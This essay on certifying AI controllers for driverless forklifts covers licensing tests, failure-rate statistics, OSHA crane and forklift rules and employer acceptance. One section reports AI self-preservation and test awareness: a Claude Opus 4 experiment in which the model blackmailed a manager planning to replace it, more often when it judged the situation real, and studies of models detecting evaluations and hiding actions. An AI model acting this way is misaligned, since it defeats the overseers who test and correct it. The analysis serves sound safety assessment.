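The procedure's weakness is that nobody can tell when the second part is complete. It gives the certifier headings to think under, but people find it hard to list what they take for granted. Fisher and colleagues therefore place much of their hope in formal methods, which use mathematics to check every possible behaviour of a system or of a model of it. Testing can never show that bad behaviour is absent. Engineers could use formal methods on a planner with written rules, such as a rule against entering a closed aisle. These methods are much harder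 to use on a large neural network that turns camera images into movements, because nobody can define "a pedestrian" exactly in terms of pixels.

### Examining an operator or testing software

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, has long argued for treating automated drivers more like human ones. *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018) reports her saying that driverless cars should pass a vision test. The cars combine several kinds of sensor to see the road, and California was not testing that combination as it tests human eyesight. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) describes an earlier, wider proposal for a licensing test from Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan. They noted that sensors and software differ among manufacturers, so performance on the road will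 vary as it does among people.

A vision test for a forklift controller might require it to read pallet labels in dim light or find a person half hidden by shrink-wrapped boxes. The examiner could score the test without understanding the model, which is a considerable advantage with learned software and lets the same test apply to competing products. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggest that familiar routines like the driving test may build more trust than technical checklists. But warehouse workers might then trust a "licensed" forklift as they would a licensed colleague, even though the forklift's licence shows much less than a person's.

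In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) thinks the methods for certifying software are more suitable for AI for now than operator licensing, which relies on exams, hours of experience and continued checks on fitness for duty, all designed for people. Lohn calls licensing AI in this way a promising direction for research but unlikely to work soon. One reason for preferring software methods is that testers can examine a single model in depth, which would take too much time and money for every member of a human workforce. Another is that human drivers differ, which gives some protection against the whole workforce failing in the same way, and copies of a single model lack that protection.

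Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a 1% chance of having picked up some dangerous habit, independently of the others. About 10 drivers will have it, and it is extremely unlikely that 50 will. Suppose instead that one AI model runs all 1,000 trucks and has a 1% chance of containing an equally dangerous fault. There is then a 99% chance that no truck has the fault and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases, but only the AI-run trucks could realistically all fail in the same week.

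Shared faults also make thorough testing worthwhile. If a developer runs 50,000 test lifts on a version that 1,000 trucks use, that is 50 lifts per truck. Testing 1,000 human drivers as thoroughly would take 50 million lifts. When testers find a fault in the model, the developer may be able to remove it from every truck at once, whereas a trainer has to correct drivers individually.

Lohn also compares AI with the failure rates that safety standards allow. The lowest graded level for aircraft software corresponds to roughly one failure per 1,000 hours. A system that classified ten images a second would need to get 99.999997% of them right to meet that level. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than 1% of the time. This comparison makes AI look worse than it is, because classifiers have improved since then and a controller can usually tolerate one misread image when another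 arrives a moment later. Still, it shows why a pass mark of 95% means very little for an action that a truck repeats all day.

Much of software certification involves reviewing code and checking that each part does what its designer intended. A learned model has little designer intention to check, so a software assessor also ends up watching what the controller does in thousands of situations. This makes the disagreement between Cummings and Lohn smaller than it first appears. A certifier could use the operator's licence to decide what to test and software testing practice to decide how many times to test it.

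In a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes driving cars in hands-free mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour on a test track. After a couple of hundred runs, the team concluded that one driver-assistance system on the market cannot reliably detect a pedestrian. One or two runs, about as many as a human candidate might face, could easily have failed to reveal the problem.

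The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has proposed a related approach for military systems, called evidence-based licensure. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) starts from the view that comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible for systems whose behaviour changes as they learn. An authority would permit a system to work only within the limits that testing had identified, and might approve some systems only when paired with particular human operators. For a forklift controller, those limits would form the operating domain, which is the stated conditions of site, load, floor, task and people nearby for which a permission holds.

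### How many hours it takes to match human drivers

None of these tests measures how often the controller would kill someone. The direct way to measure that is to let the controller work and count the deaths, but deaths are so rare that this takes a very long time.

Suppose harmful events happen at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is then

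*e*^(−*rn*)

A harmful-event rate *r* is still reasonably compatible with a clean record if it gives at least a 5% chance of no harmful event in *n* hours. The highest such rate satisfies *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. For separate attempts, *n* can count attempts instead of hours. For example, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 out of 60 simulated robot tasks, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

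To apply this to forklifts, we need the death rate with human operators. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 70 deaths a year involving forklifts in the early 2020s. Nobody seems to count operating hours, so we can only estimate them roughly. Nearly 800,000 people in the United States drive industrial trucks as their main job. If each spends 1,500 hours a year at the controls, that makes 1.2 billion hours, and other staff who drive occasionally might bring the total to 1.5 billion. That gives roughly one death per 21 million hours.

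To show with 95% confidence that a controller is no worse, its developer would need three times as many hours without a death, or about 64 million. A driverless truck might run 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, so a fleet of 1,000 would need about 13 years. This result depends heavily on the estimate of human hours.

| Assumed US forklift hours a year | Hours per death | Death-free hours needed | Years for 1,000 trucks |
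|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 11 million | 32 million | 6 |
| 1.5 billion | 21 million | 64 million | 13 |
| 3 billion | 43 million | 129 million | 26 |

The 13-year figure assumes that no deaths occur during the test. A controller exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through 64 million hours without a death. One twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe about 74%. If a single death occurs, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet must run for roughly 20 years.

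The human rate is also a poor benchmark in some respects. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that human drivers working in conditions comparable to an automated vehicle's are hard to find, and that a lower total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Both problems apply to forklifts. The national figure includes building sites and loading docks, so a mediocre controller on a flat, quiet warehouse floor might beat it easily.

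The transfer of risk comes from removing the driver. Overturning trucks caused about a quarter of the forklift deaths in the 1991 and 1992 count, and most of the victims were presumably driving. A driverless truck can't kill its driver, so it could cut total deaths by about a quarter while remaining just as dangerous to people on foot. If we exclude overturning deaths from the human rate, the controller needs about 85 million hours without a death, which would take the fleet 17 years.

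*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series that Cummings helped to organize, calls this a "chicken-or-egg dilemma". Developers need proper assurance before they can deploy autonomous systems at scale, but they can't complete that assurance without deploying at scale. The report suggests that regulation could help by allowing calculated risks.

### When the hours are not independent

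The 3/*n* rule treats 1,000 trucks running for an hour as equivalent to one truck running for 1,000 hours. This is roughly right for worn tyres, which fail on different trucks at different times. It is much less reasonable for faults in a shared model.

A thousand trucks running the same model from January to December go through only one Christmas rush and one winter of low sun through the skylights, so their record contains far fewer independent observations than operating hours. If the model fails only when a supplier changes to reflective wrapping, a year without that wrapping cannot expose the fault, however many trucks are running. When the wrapping arrives, they may all fail within days. Software changes reduce the record's value further, because the earlier hours belong to an earlier version.

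Attempts at the same site also tend to resemble each other. Statisticians can allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of attempts at each site and ρ measures how strongly results at one site go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a developer makes 50 attempts at each of 20 sites, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 5.9, so the 1,000 attempts are worth about 170 independent ones. The developer would learn more from 10 attempts at each of 100 sites, although the total is the same. In practice, developers will prefer many attempts at a few friendly customers' warehouses, because that is much easier to arrange.

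No formula can correct for situations the controller never encountered. A certifier can at least ask for the operating record broken down by site, season, load and software version, and refuse to count additional hours from nearly identical conditions.

### Learning more from fewer hours

Counting near misses instead of deaths is one way to shorten the test. A tester might record every time a person comes within the truck's stopping distance while it is moving. If human drivers have 10,000 such events for every death, they have one about every 2,100 hours. Showing that an AI controller matches that rate would take around 6,400 hours without an event, which a fleet of 1,000 trucks could complete in half a day.

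The ratio between near misses and deaths may differ for AI controllers. A controller that brakes late but always stops could have many near misses and never hurt anyone. Another might keep a generous distance from people it recognizes but fail to recognize someone kneeling on the floor, so it could have few near misses before it injures someone. Near misses are most useful when testers also find out what caused each one and check whether the same cause could have led to something worse.

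Testers can also stage hard situations instead of waiting for them. If a person steps out from behind racking once every 200 hours of ordinary work, 1,000 such cases would take 200,000 hours of driving to occur, but testers could stage them in a few weeks. A controller that handles all 1,000 without a failure probably fails in less than 0.3% of such cases, or less than one such failure per 67,000 working hours.

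One failure per 67,000 hours is still far too many if each might kill someone, but the safety-rated layer should catch most of them. If the scanner misses 1 in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the controller's failures, the combined rate falls below one per 67 million hours. That would be lower than the estimated human death rate from all causes, though it covers only this one kind of accident. Lohn notes that engineers regularly build reliable systems from less reliable parts this way, provided the parts are properly independent. They may not be independent here, because a person leaning in from a ladder might confuse the camera and also be outside the scanner's plane.

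Simulation can supply many more attempts, if it matches reality closely enough. Testers can check the match by running some of the same cases on a real truck. Suppose a controller succeeds in 96% of 20,000 simulated lifts. Testers pick 200 of those cases at random and repeat them on a real truck. In these 200 cases, the controller succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 89% on the truck. The simulation is too easy by 6 percentage points, so a better estimate of real performance is 96 − 6 = 90%. The 96% is precise because it comes from 20,000 lifts, but the correction is less precise because it depends on only 200 real ones. A simulator may also omit cues that matter. Fisher and colleagues mention the sounds and vibrations that alert a pilot to a problem, and a forklift simulator might similarly leave out the creak of a splitting pallet.

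The people running a test can also bias the comparison. A robotics engineer who wants the new model to win may place the pallet a little straighter before its turn. Random order and blinding prevent much of this, because the person setting up each attempt doesn't know which model comes next. An article by a developer of autonomous shuttles, published by the World Economic Forum (2018), recommends testing self-driving vehicles the way researchers test new medicines.

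Roboticists began to do this more seriously in 2025. The Toyota Research Institute compared robot models in blind, randomized trials, with about 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The RoboArena project had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks, which made it harder for developers to prepare for them. The evaluators compared pairs of models in more than 600 tests, without knowing which model was which.

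A forklift trial could assign lifts in random order to human drivers, the old software and the new software, with scorers who see only where each load ends up. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a controller that places 95% of pallets correctly from one that places 90%, testers would need about 430 lifts with each, which a warehouse could do in a few days. The trial would show which controller stacks better, which matters to the employer and is some evidence about safety. It would be far too small to compare rates of serious injury.

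### Training to the test

Once a certificate has commercial value, developers will train their controllers to get it. A human driver who practises the test course learns skills that carry over to other aisles, but a model may learn little beyond the course, even if its developer doesn't cheat. The models that failed in the LIBERO-Plus tests when the camera moved are an example.

Even if a certifier keeps the test cases secret and changes them often, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose the pass mark is 48 correct lifts out of 50. A controller with a true success rate of 90% has about an 11% chance of passing. If its developer submits ten slightly different versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is 69%. People retake tests too, but they usually practise in between, and few can take ten in a week. A certifier should therefore count every attempt,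 publish the number, and raise the standard for later attempts.

The scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the examiner deducts points for touching the racking but not for blocking a walkway, training will tend to produce a controller that keeps clear of the racking by driving on the walkway. The minimum rate of work similarly encourages haste. Testers could look for such behaviour by measuring a few things that don't count towards the score.

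### Behaving differently during a test

A machine can also pass because it behaves differently during the test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a learned model might come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

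Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and people scored 0.92. Later models are probably better at it.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model work as an email assistant at an invented company, where it found out that a manager planned to replace it. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it had stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it had stated that it was a test. This is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to one belief might also have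 affected its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, went further in 2025 by altering how much models reasoned about being tested. The more aware models were of a test, the less often they hid their actions.

These experiments used text and fictional offices, so it isn't clear how far they apply to robots. A vision-language-action model that outputs the next second of movement may be unable to reason about examiners. A language model that plans a robot's work can, and it might treat a row of traffic cones and a plastic dummy as signs of a test. A simulated warehouse would be even easier to recognize. But a forklift test can use a real truck, pallets and aisle, which makes it more like ordinary work than most chatbot tests are.

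A controller could also behave differently during a test without recognizing it as a test. If its training data showed people driving slowly near high-visibility vests, and the examiner always wears one, it will drive slowly near the examiner but might give less room to a colleague in a grey jumper. An examiner couldn't tell this apart from deliberate deception by watching the controller, and the colleague would be in the same danger either way.

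Some planners record their reasoning in words, and an examiner should search those records for any mention of a test. Finding none wouldn't prove much, because a model may respond to a cue without recording it. Comparing the controller's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on ordinary shifts is probably more useful. If it passes people at 0.9 metres per second during the test and 1.4 metres per second the following week, with similar loads and aisles, the test result doesn't describe how it operates in normal use. Examiners could also stage a few unannounced cases during normal work, such as a damaged pallet in the usual delivery. They would need the employer's agreement and would have to keep staff safe.

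## The employer's evaluation at the worksite

An AI controller that passes an examiner's test still has to work at a worksite the examiner may never have seen. For human operators, US rules make the employer responsible for checking that they can do the job there. This requirement was nearly dropped for crane operators in the 2010s, and the dispute produced a detailed record of what an employer can learn about an operator that a testing body can't.

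### How US crane rules almost dropped the employer's check

From 1979, OSHA's construction rules made employers largely responsible for crane operators' competence, requiring them to let only workers "qualified by training or experience" run the equipment. Crane accidents continued to kill and injure construction workers, and in 2003 OSHA set up a committee of crane users, manufacturers, unions, insurers and others to negotiate a new rule. According to OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018), the committee decided that the general duty on employers was ineffective, and that safety would not improve much unless accredited outside bodies verified the testing of operators.

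The resulting 2010 rule gave most crane operators until November 2014 to get a certificate or licence. A certificate from an outside body had to state the type of crane and its lifting capacity, and the holder could operate cranes of that type up to that capacity. Employers had to make sure that their operators were competent only until the deadline. After that, OSHA would require no proof of competence beyond the certificate or licence. A few people objected during the rulemaking, but most supported the plan.

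Stronger objections came after publication. The two testing bodies that had certified most operators issued certificates by type alone, and one commenter estimated that about 83% of certified operators would not meet the new rule. Many in the industry were also surprised that the employer's duty would end, and some called this a step backwards in safety. OSHA postponed the deadline to 2017 and then to 2018, and meanwhile had more than 40 visits, calls and meetings with people in the industry. Every employer it contacted evaluated operators whether or not they had a certificate, and all the company representatives said they wouldn't let anyone run a crane based on a certificate alone. Some employers compared the certificate to a learner's permit.

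The operating engineers' union explained why. The practical test for a certificate covered hoisting a load, lowering it and guiding it through a course. The union said the test left out work such as lifting unstable or oddly shaped loads, working from a barge, judging the wind, operating near power lines, sharing a lift with another crane and making "blind picks", in which the operator can't see the load. Recreating all of this at a training site would be too expensive.

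OSHA also pointed to the collapse of a crane owned by Deep South Crane & Rigging, which killed four people. The operator was certified for that type of crane, but its controls differed significantly from those the operator knew. In another fatal accident, an operator who was lifting longer pipes than before set the boom at the wrong angle. Certification for the right type of crane would not have prevented either accident.

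OSHA's 2018 rule made the employer's evaluation permanent and certification by lifting capacity optional. Hardly anyone could identify a safety benefit from certifying by capacity, and it could be inconvenient. One employer's operator, who was certified for cranes of up to 21 tons, had to take a separate exam for cranes of up to 75 tons to run a 23-ton crane. OSHA decided that employers could consider capacity in their own evaluations, along with all the other differences among cranes of the same type.

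OSHA estimated that the evaluations, paperwork and extra training would cost about $1.64 million a year for some 117,000 operators, or $14 each. The figure is low because most employers were already doing the evaluations. Dropping the capacity requirement would save $25.7 million once and $426,000 a year after that. Over ten years, OSHA expected a net saving of $1.8 million to $2.4 million a year, depending on the discount rate.

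The evidence for requiring both a certificate and an employer's evaluation is good but uneven. Employers had assessed operators without compulsory certificates for about three decades, and OSHA judged that this had not reduced accidents caused by operator error. A rule relying on certificates alone never took effect, so the evidence against it comes from employers' experience and individual accidents. One commenter argued that by keeping the employer's evaluation, OSHA had conceded that certificates were unnecessary. OSHA replied that the certificate is an independent check of basic knowledge and skill, while the employer checks whether the operator can do particular tasks on particular equipment.

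Haag Engineering, a firm that investigates crane accidents, considered the alternative of a separate certificate for every crane model. It concluded that writing tests for the existing models would take decades, and that new models would keep arriving before anyone had tests for them. Developers release new versions of AI models much faster than manufacturers release new cranes.

### British forklifts and European trains

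L117, HSE's code of practice for ride-on lift trucks, describes the three stages of British forklift training. Basic training covers the skills needed for a type of truck. Specific job training covers the truck's attachments and the conditions of the job, such as slopes, racking or loading bays. Familiarisation starts with simple tasks and includes the site's layout, rules and emergency procedures. The employer should authorise the driver in writing only after the driver has completed all three stages.

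An outside trainer can provide the basic stage of training, and a driver can show the certificate to another employer. The new employer still has to train the driver on whatever is new about the truck and the site. This resembles how the United States divides the work for crane operators, except that Britain does not require forklift drivers to pass an outside test.

Under Directive 2007/59/EC, train drivers in the European Union hold two documents. A national authority issues a licence showing that the driver meets minimum requirements for age, health, education and general professional knowledge. The licence belongs to the driver and is valid across the EU. The railway company then issues its own certificate, which names the rolling stock the driver may drive and the lines they may drive on. If the driver leaves the company, the certificate lapses but the licence remains valid. The driver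 brings copies of their training and experience records to the next company, which must take them into account.

A train can need more than a kilometre to stop, so the driver has to know where signals and gradients are before they come into view. In a few situations, such as disruption or the delivery of a new train, a driver without a certificate for the line may drive if someone who has one sits alongside. A similar arrangement could help an AI controller at a new site, provided the person who knows the building can stop the machine.

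### When the operator moves to another site

For forklifts, OSHA compares the old and new sites topic by topic to see whether the new situation is substantially the same as the one the driver trained for. A driver who moves between an employer's warehouses needs no more training on ramps and narrow aisles if these are similar, but does need more training on loads that differ significantly in composition or stability. In its 1999 letter to the American Trucking Associations, OSHA warned against assuming that someone "generally trained in, for example, warehouse operations" is ready for every warehouse.

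An AI controller would need the same comparison on more topics. Two warehouses with identical racking might have different skylights, floor reflections, pallet labels and gaps in wireless coverage. A driver would hardly notice most of these differences, but any of them might affect a controller. GXO plans to put Digit into two more warehouses in 2027. The robot's record of moving more than 100,000 totes in Georgia would be only partial evidence that it is ready for them.

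Employers also can't evaluate a forklift driver by video. A librarian at Ohio's workers' compensation bureau asked OSHA whether a qualified person could evaluate a driver over a live stream. OSHA (2025) replied in April that trainees may operate a truck only under direct supervision, so the evaluator must be at the site during practical training and evaluation. The letter doesn't give a safety reason, but a remote evaluator can't turn off the truck or see what is happening off camera.

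The letter is about people and doesn't bind anyone installing an AI controller. Its reasoning would still rule out accepting a controller based on a supplier's video, or with only an engineer watching a dashboard in another state. But a remote engineer may see things that nobody in the aisle can, such as the controller classifying a crouching worker as a carton. It is probably best to have both someone at the site who can stop the truck and someone, possibly elsewhere, who can read its data.

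### Dividing the work for an AI controller

Each of these systems separates general competence from competence with a particular machine at a particular place. A similar division could apply to an AI controller, but it would involve three organizations.

| Operator | General competence | Particular machine | Particular site |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crane operator | Outside test, audited employer program or government licence | Employer's evaluation | The same evaluation, for the assigned work |
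| British forklift driver | Basic training | Specific job training | Familiarisation, then the employer's authorisation |
| EU train driver | National licence | Railway company's certificate, naming rolling stock | The same certificate, naming lines |
| AI controller (possible split) | Developer's evidence for a model version | Integrator's tests on the installed machine | Employer's acceptance |

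The developer would supply test results, including failures, for a stated version of the model and describe the conditions the tests covered. The integrator would show that this version works with the cameras, motors and brakes of the actual truck. The employer would decide whether the model and truck together can do the assigned work in its own building. If one company does two of these jobs, it should produce both sets of evidence.

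American standards for industrial mobile robots already divide the duties this way. According to ANSI, which approves US national standards, Part 1 of R15.08 has the manufacturer document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risks are acceptable and pass on the information integrators and users need. Part 2 covers fitting robots to a site, including configuring and customizing them, according to Robotics & Automation News' *A3 unveils new safety standard for industrial mobile robot systems* (2023).

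Part 3, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, is for users and was published in April 2026. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade group that developed it, describes it as guidance for keeping risk acceptable throughout the machinery's life. It emphasizes risk assessment and managing changes to both the robot application and the "current operating environment" (A3, 2026). A comparable US document for fixed industrial robots came out in October 2025 and covers user requirements that, according to The Robot Report, the ISO standards leave out.

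R15.08 is voluntary, and driverless reach trucks come under other standards. But it distinguishes the environment the manufacturer specified from the one in the building, which is a useful way to think about the employer's task. The employer has to compare the two and deal with any differences.

During OSHA's crane rulemaking, an advisory committee recommended requiring operators to meet the definition of a "qualified person". OSHA declined because someone could in some cases meet that definition just by holding a certificate, which would have defeated the purpose of a separate evaluation. A rule that let an employer accept an AI controller by filing the supplier's test report would have the same flaw.

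### An acceptance, from paperwork to supervised work

Suppose the integrator has fitted the controller to the reach truck, and the warehouse manager must decide whether to use it. The manager first compares the conditions covered by the developer's evidence with those in the warehouse. The developer tested on flat, dry floors with sealed cartons, but this warehouse also has a ramp, a cold-store door that fogs the cameras, and drums. For each difference, the manager can ask for more evidence, arrange a test, or leave that area or load out of the operating domain.

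The integrator then repeats the machine tests on site. If dust near the loading doors cuts the truck's braking rate by 30%, its stopping distance from 2 metres per second rises from 2.6 metres to about 3.5. A protective field set for a cleaner floor could then be too short. The integrator should also check what happens when the wireless connection drops while the forks are raised.

After hours, the employer stages difficult cases with its own stock. The existing drivers should help choose them, because they know which supplier's pallets split, which labels peel off and where people cut between the racks. The developer probably has none of this information, and it may be the employer's most valuable contribution.

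If these tests go well, the truck can begin real work under supervision, as a trainee would. The crane rule likewise allows an experienced, certified operator to run unfamiliar equipment under supervision before the employer has finished the evaluation. The employer might start the truck in one aisle with low shelves, on a quiet shift, with a supervisor holding a stop button. It could then add higher shelves, busier shifts and more kinds of load, one at a time.

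The supervisor can't be the main protection against a collision. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to press the button, a truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. The safety-rated layer has to protect people who step out suddenly. The supervisor is there to catch slower mistakes that this layer doesn't prevent, such as a pallet going into the racking crooked or a truck waiting in front of a fire door.

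At 20 lifts an hour for 16 hours a day, the truck makes 3,200 lifts in ten days of supervised work. If the supervisor never has to step in, the rate of lifts needing help is below about 1 in 1,000 by the 3/*n* rule, assuming that the lifts are independent and the supervisor misses nothing. The truck could still need help with one lift every three days. The 160 hours of supervision would cost $6,400 at $40 an hour, compared with the $14 a year OSHA estimated for each crane operator.

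People also get bored watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and then they miss things. Short turns would help, and so would a second person reviewing recordings of a random sample of lifts. The supervisor should log every intervention, even those that later seem unnecessary, because the employer may otherwise be tempted to explain away the awkward ones.

Finally, someone at the employer has to sign the acceptance. Like OSHA's record for cranes, it should include the evaluator's name and signature, the date, and the equipment details. It should also list the model version, the operating domain, and any tasks reserved for people, such as inspecting the truck or handling drums.

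A warehouse that buys ten identical trucks running the same model version shouldn't need ten full acceptances. The staged cases and most of the supervised work could count for all ten, but each truck's brakes, sensors and camera alignment would need separate checks. An employer can't share results this way among human drivers, because each driver needs an evaluation.

Another OSHA shortcut would be riskier to copy for AI controllers. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that an operator who has passed an evaluation on a large crane in a complex configuration may not need another for a smaller, simpler crane of the same type and operating system, if the tasks are similar. The employer must be able to show that the second crane doesn't require substantially different skills. This works because people who can do the harder job can usually do the easier one, but an AI controller might manage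 a tall truck and fail on a short one because the camera is lower.

### What a supervisor can't see

A good forklift trainer learns a lot from watching a driver look over a shoulder before reversing, slow before a blind corner or hesitate at a damaged pallet. The trainer can also ask why the driver did these things and get a useful answer. Signs like these provide much of the evidence that a human driver can recognize and avert risks.

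A driverless truck gives the trainer fewer signs of why it acts than a human driver does, and those signs are harder to interpret. If it slows at a corner, it may have predicted that someone could step out, or it may have reacted to a shadow. Both look the same to the trainer, who might pass a controller that speeds through the corner when the shadow is gone. The trainer could ask a language-model planner for its reasons, but the answer might not describe what caused the movement.

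The truck's data could help distinguish the two, but the employer may not have access to it. The developer may hold the records and treat them as confidential, or provide only a dashboard that counts completed moves. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation's requirement to record safety-related decisions wouldn't solve this problem, because it applies only to software that ensures a safety function, and manufacturers keep the data to prove conformity to national authorities on request.

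Access to the data wouldn't be enough if nobody at the warehouse could interpret it. OSHA requires a forklift evaluator to have the knowledge, training and experience to judge operators' competence. Few people would meet that standard for an AI controller. A forklift trainer knows when a load is about to shift but probably can't read a perception log, and for many robotics engineers it is the other way round. An employer could have a trainer and an engineer evaluate the truck together, and require both to approve it before it starts work.

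Without access to the model, employers can measure how far the truck stays from people, how often it drops or damages a load, and whether it asks for help when it should. They can also change one condition at a time, for example by covering a skylight, to see whether the truck behaves differently. But they can't easily tell whether their results are normal. If a supervisor steps in 12 times in 1,000 lifts, that may be typical of a new installation, or it may be four times the rate at other sites and a sign that something is wrong.

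### Outside assessors and shared evidence

An outside assessor who had seen the same controller in 30 warehouses could answer that question. OSHA asked in its crane rulemaking whether it should require independent evaluators. The only commenter who responded directly opposed this, arguing that such evaluators might not be available and would be no more effective than the employer. This is plausible for cranes because an employer with experienced operators knows the equipment and the work. An employer using an AI controller knows the work but probably not the controller, so the case for outside help is stronger.

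Robot suppliers have hoped to avoid this expense. In Automation World's *Mobile Robot Safety Standard Published*, Melonee Wise, then chief executive of the robot maker Fetch Robotics, predicted that R15.08 would let customers deploy mobile robots without an independent safety assessment. The Robot Report later urged customers to require their integrators to comply with Part 2. That is sensible, but customers who lack the expertise to judge a controller may also be unable to check an integrator's claim of compliance.

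An assessor who visits for two days won't know about the pallets that split, and one who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Qualified assessors would also be scarce at first. One possible compromise is the crane rule's "audited employer program," in which an outside auditor checks how an employer tests its operators instead of testing each operator. A large logistics company could run its own acceptances under such an audit, but a small warehouse with two trucks would probably have to hire an assessor.

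Neither arrangement works well if the developer keeps its evidence to itself. A reasonable duty to share would cover the test results for each version, including failures, as well as known limits, serious incidents at other sites, and the truck's own records in a form the employer can read. Developers will object that this exposes trade secrets and helps anyone who sues them. Disclosing how the controller behaves, but not how it works, would partly address the first objection. The second is harder to address, but an employer needs a list of known failures to decide where the truck shouldn't go. GXO can probably negotiate for such a list, but a small warehouse would depend on a legal duty to get one.

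A public register could hold some of this evidence. British Columbia has a database of crane operators' certification and experience, with at least three levels of qualification. OSHA considered copying it but decided that running the system and verifying entries for the whole United States would be impractical. AI controllers should be easier to track than 117,000 crane operators, because there are far fewer model versions than people and the machines can record their own hours and stops. An entry might show that version 4.2 had worked in 30 warehouses, that three of them had stopped using it for drums, and why. The manager with the reach truck could then take drums off the list before the trial began.

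## Renewal, retraining and withdrawal of permission

Drivers, trucks and warehouses keep changing after an employer signs an acceptance. The rules for human operators deal with this by requiring new checks both on set dates and when something changes or goes wrong. An AI controller probably needs both kinds of check, though for different reasons, because its skills don't fade without practice but its developer can alter it overnight.

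### Checks on a date and checks after an event

US employers must evaluate forklift drivers at least every three years, and crane certificates typically last five. To carry passengers, a US pilot must generally have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The forklift rule requires no recent practice, so a driver who spends two years in the office can return to the truck without needing refresher training, provided the last evaluation is recent enough and the truck and workplace are much as they were.

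OSHA first proposed evaluating drivers every year, and employers' groups objected to the cost and paperwork. A few commenters preferred every two years, but OSHA noted that they offered no data to support two over three. It settled on three because other parts of the rule would catch problems sooner. It doesn't seem to have based the period on measurements of how fast drivers lose skill. The evaluation can be brief, with someone qualified watching the driver do several typical jobs and asking a few questions.

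A near miss, a failed evaluation or a relevant change in the workplace triggers refresher training, which has no fixed schedule. OSHA's examples of such changes include new paving, rearranged racks and building work that narrows an aisle.

In 1999 a union asked OSHA whether a driver has to stop working until refresher training is done. OSHA replied that the rule does not absolutely require the driver to stop immediately after an incident. The employer has to decide about only one driver, and can consider how serious the incident was and how likely it is to happen again. A driver who scrapes an empty pallet might finish the shift, while one who nearly reverses into a colleague probably shouldn't.

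### How drivers' skills change after training

The forklift rule drew on a 1984 study by Harvey Cohen and Roger Jensen, *Measuring the Effectiveness of an Industrial Lift Truck Safety Training Program*. Observers in two warehouses sampled drivers' ordinary work and scored 14 kinds of driving behaviour. The error rate was the proportion of observed behaviours that were incorrect.

In the first warehouse, Cohen and Jensen divided the drivers into three groups. One received training, another received training and feedback on its performance, and a control group stayed untrained until a second round. OSHA gives these average error rates:

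| Drivers in the first warehouse | Before training | After first round | After second round | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, trained in the second round | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23 | – |
| Training | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | – |
| Training and feedback | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | – |
| All trained drivers | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The control group improved slightly before receiving any training, apparently because its drivers copied their trained colleagues. Untrained drivers may also have influenced trained ones. Towards the end of the first round, the three groups' error rates converged, suggesting that the training was wearing off. Observers also saw problems at blind junctions, where signalling and giving way work only if both drivers know the routine. Once everyone had been trained, error rates fell further, even among drivers who received no more instruction.

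In the second warehouse, Cohen and Jensen trained all the drivers at once and gave them all feedback. The error rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and then to 0.07 three months later. This avoided mixing trained and untrained drivers but left no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from drivers knowing they were being watched. OSHA expected accidents to fall by about the same percentage as errors, which is plausible, but Cohen and Jensen did not test this because they counted only errors, not injuries.

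These drivers were using their skills every day, but people who stop practising usually get worse, though the exact rate is unknown. Earlier reviews linked longer gaps to greater losses, but *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that those reviews relied on a modest number of studies, mostly of short gaps. Much of the detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that after a year, trainees kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 92%.

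Skill loss depends on the task as well as the time since last practice. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline within four to six months, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts about a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* found no precise time frame for the decline of surgical skills, but the earliest reported losses were at 11 weeks.

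None of this shows that a three-year interval is wrong for forklifts. Daily work probably maintains drivers' ordinary lifting and steering skills, especially among careful colleagues, but it gives them no practice at staying in the seat during a tip-over.

### What can change when the model doesn't

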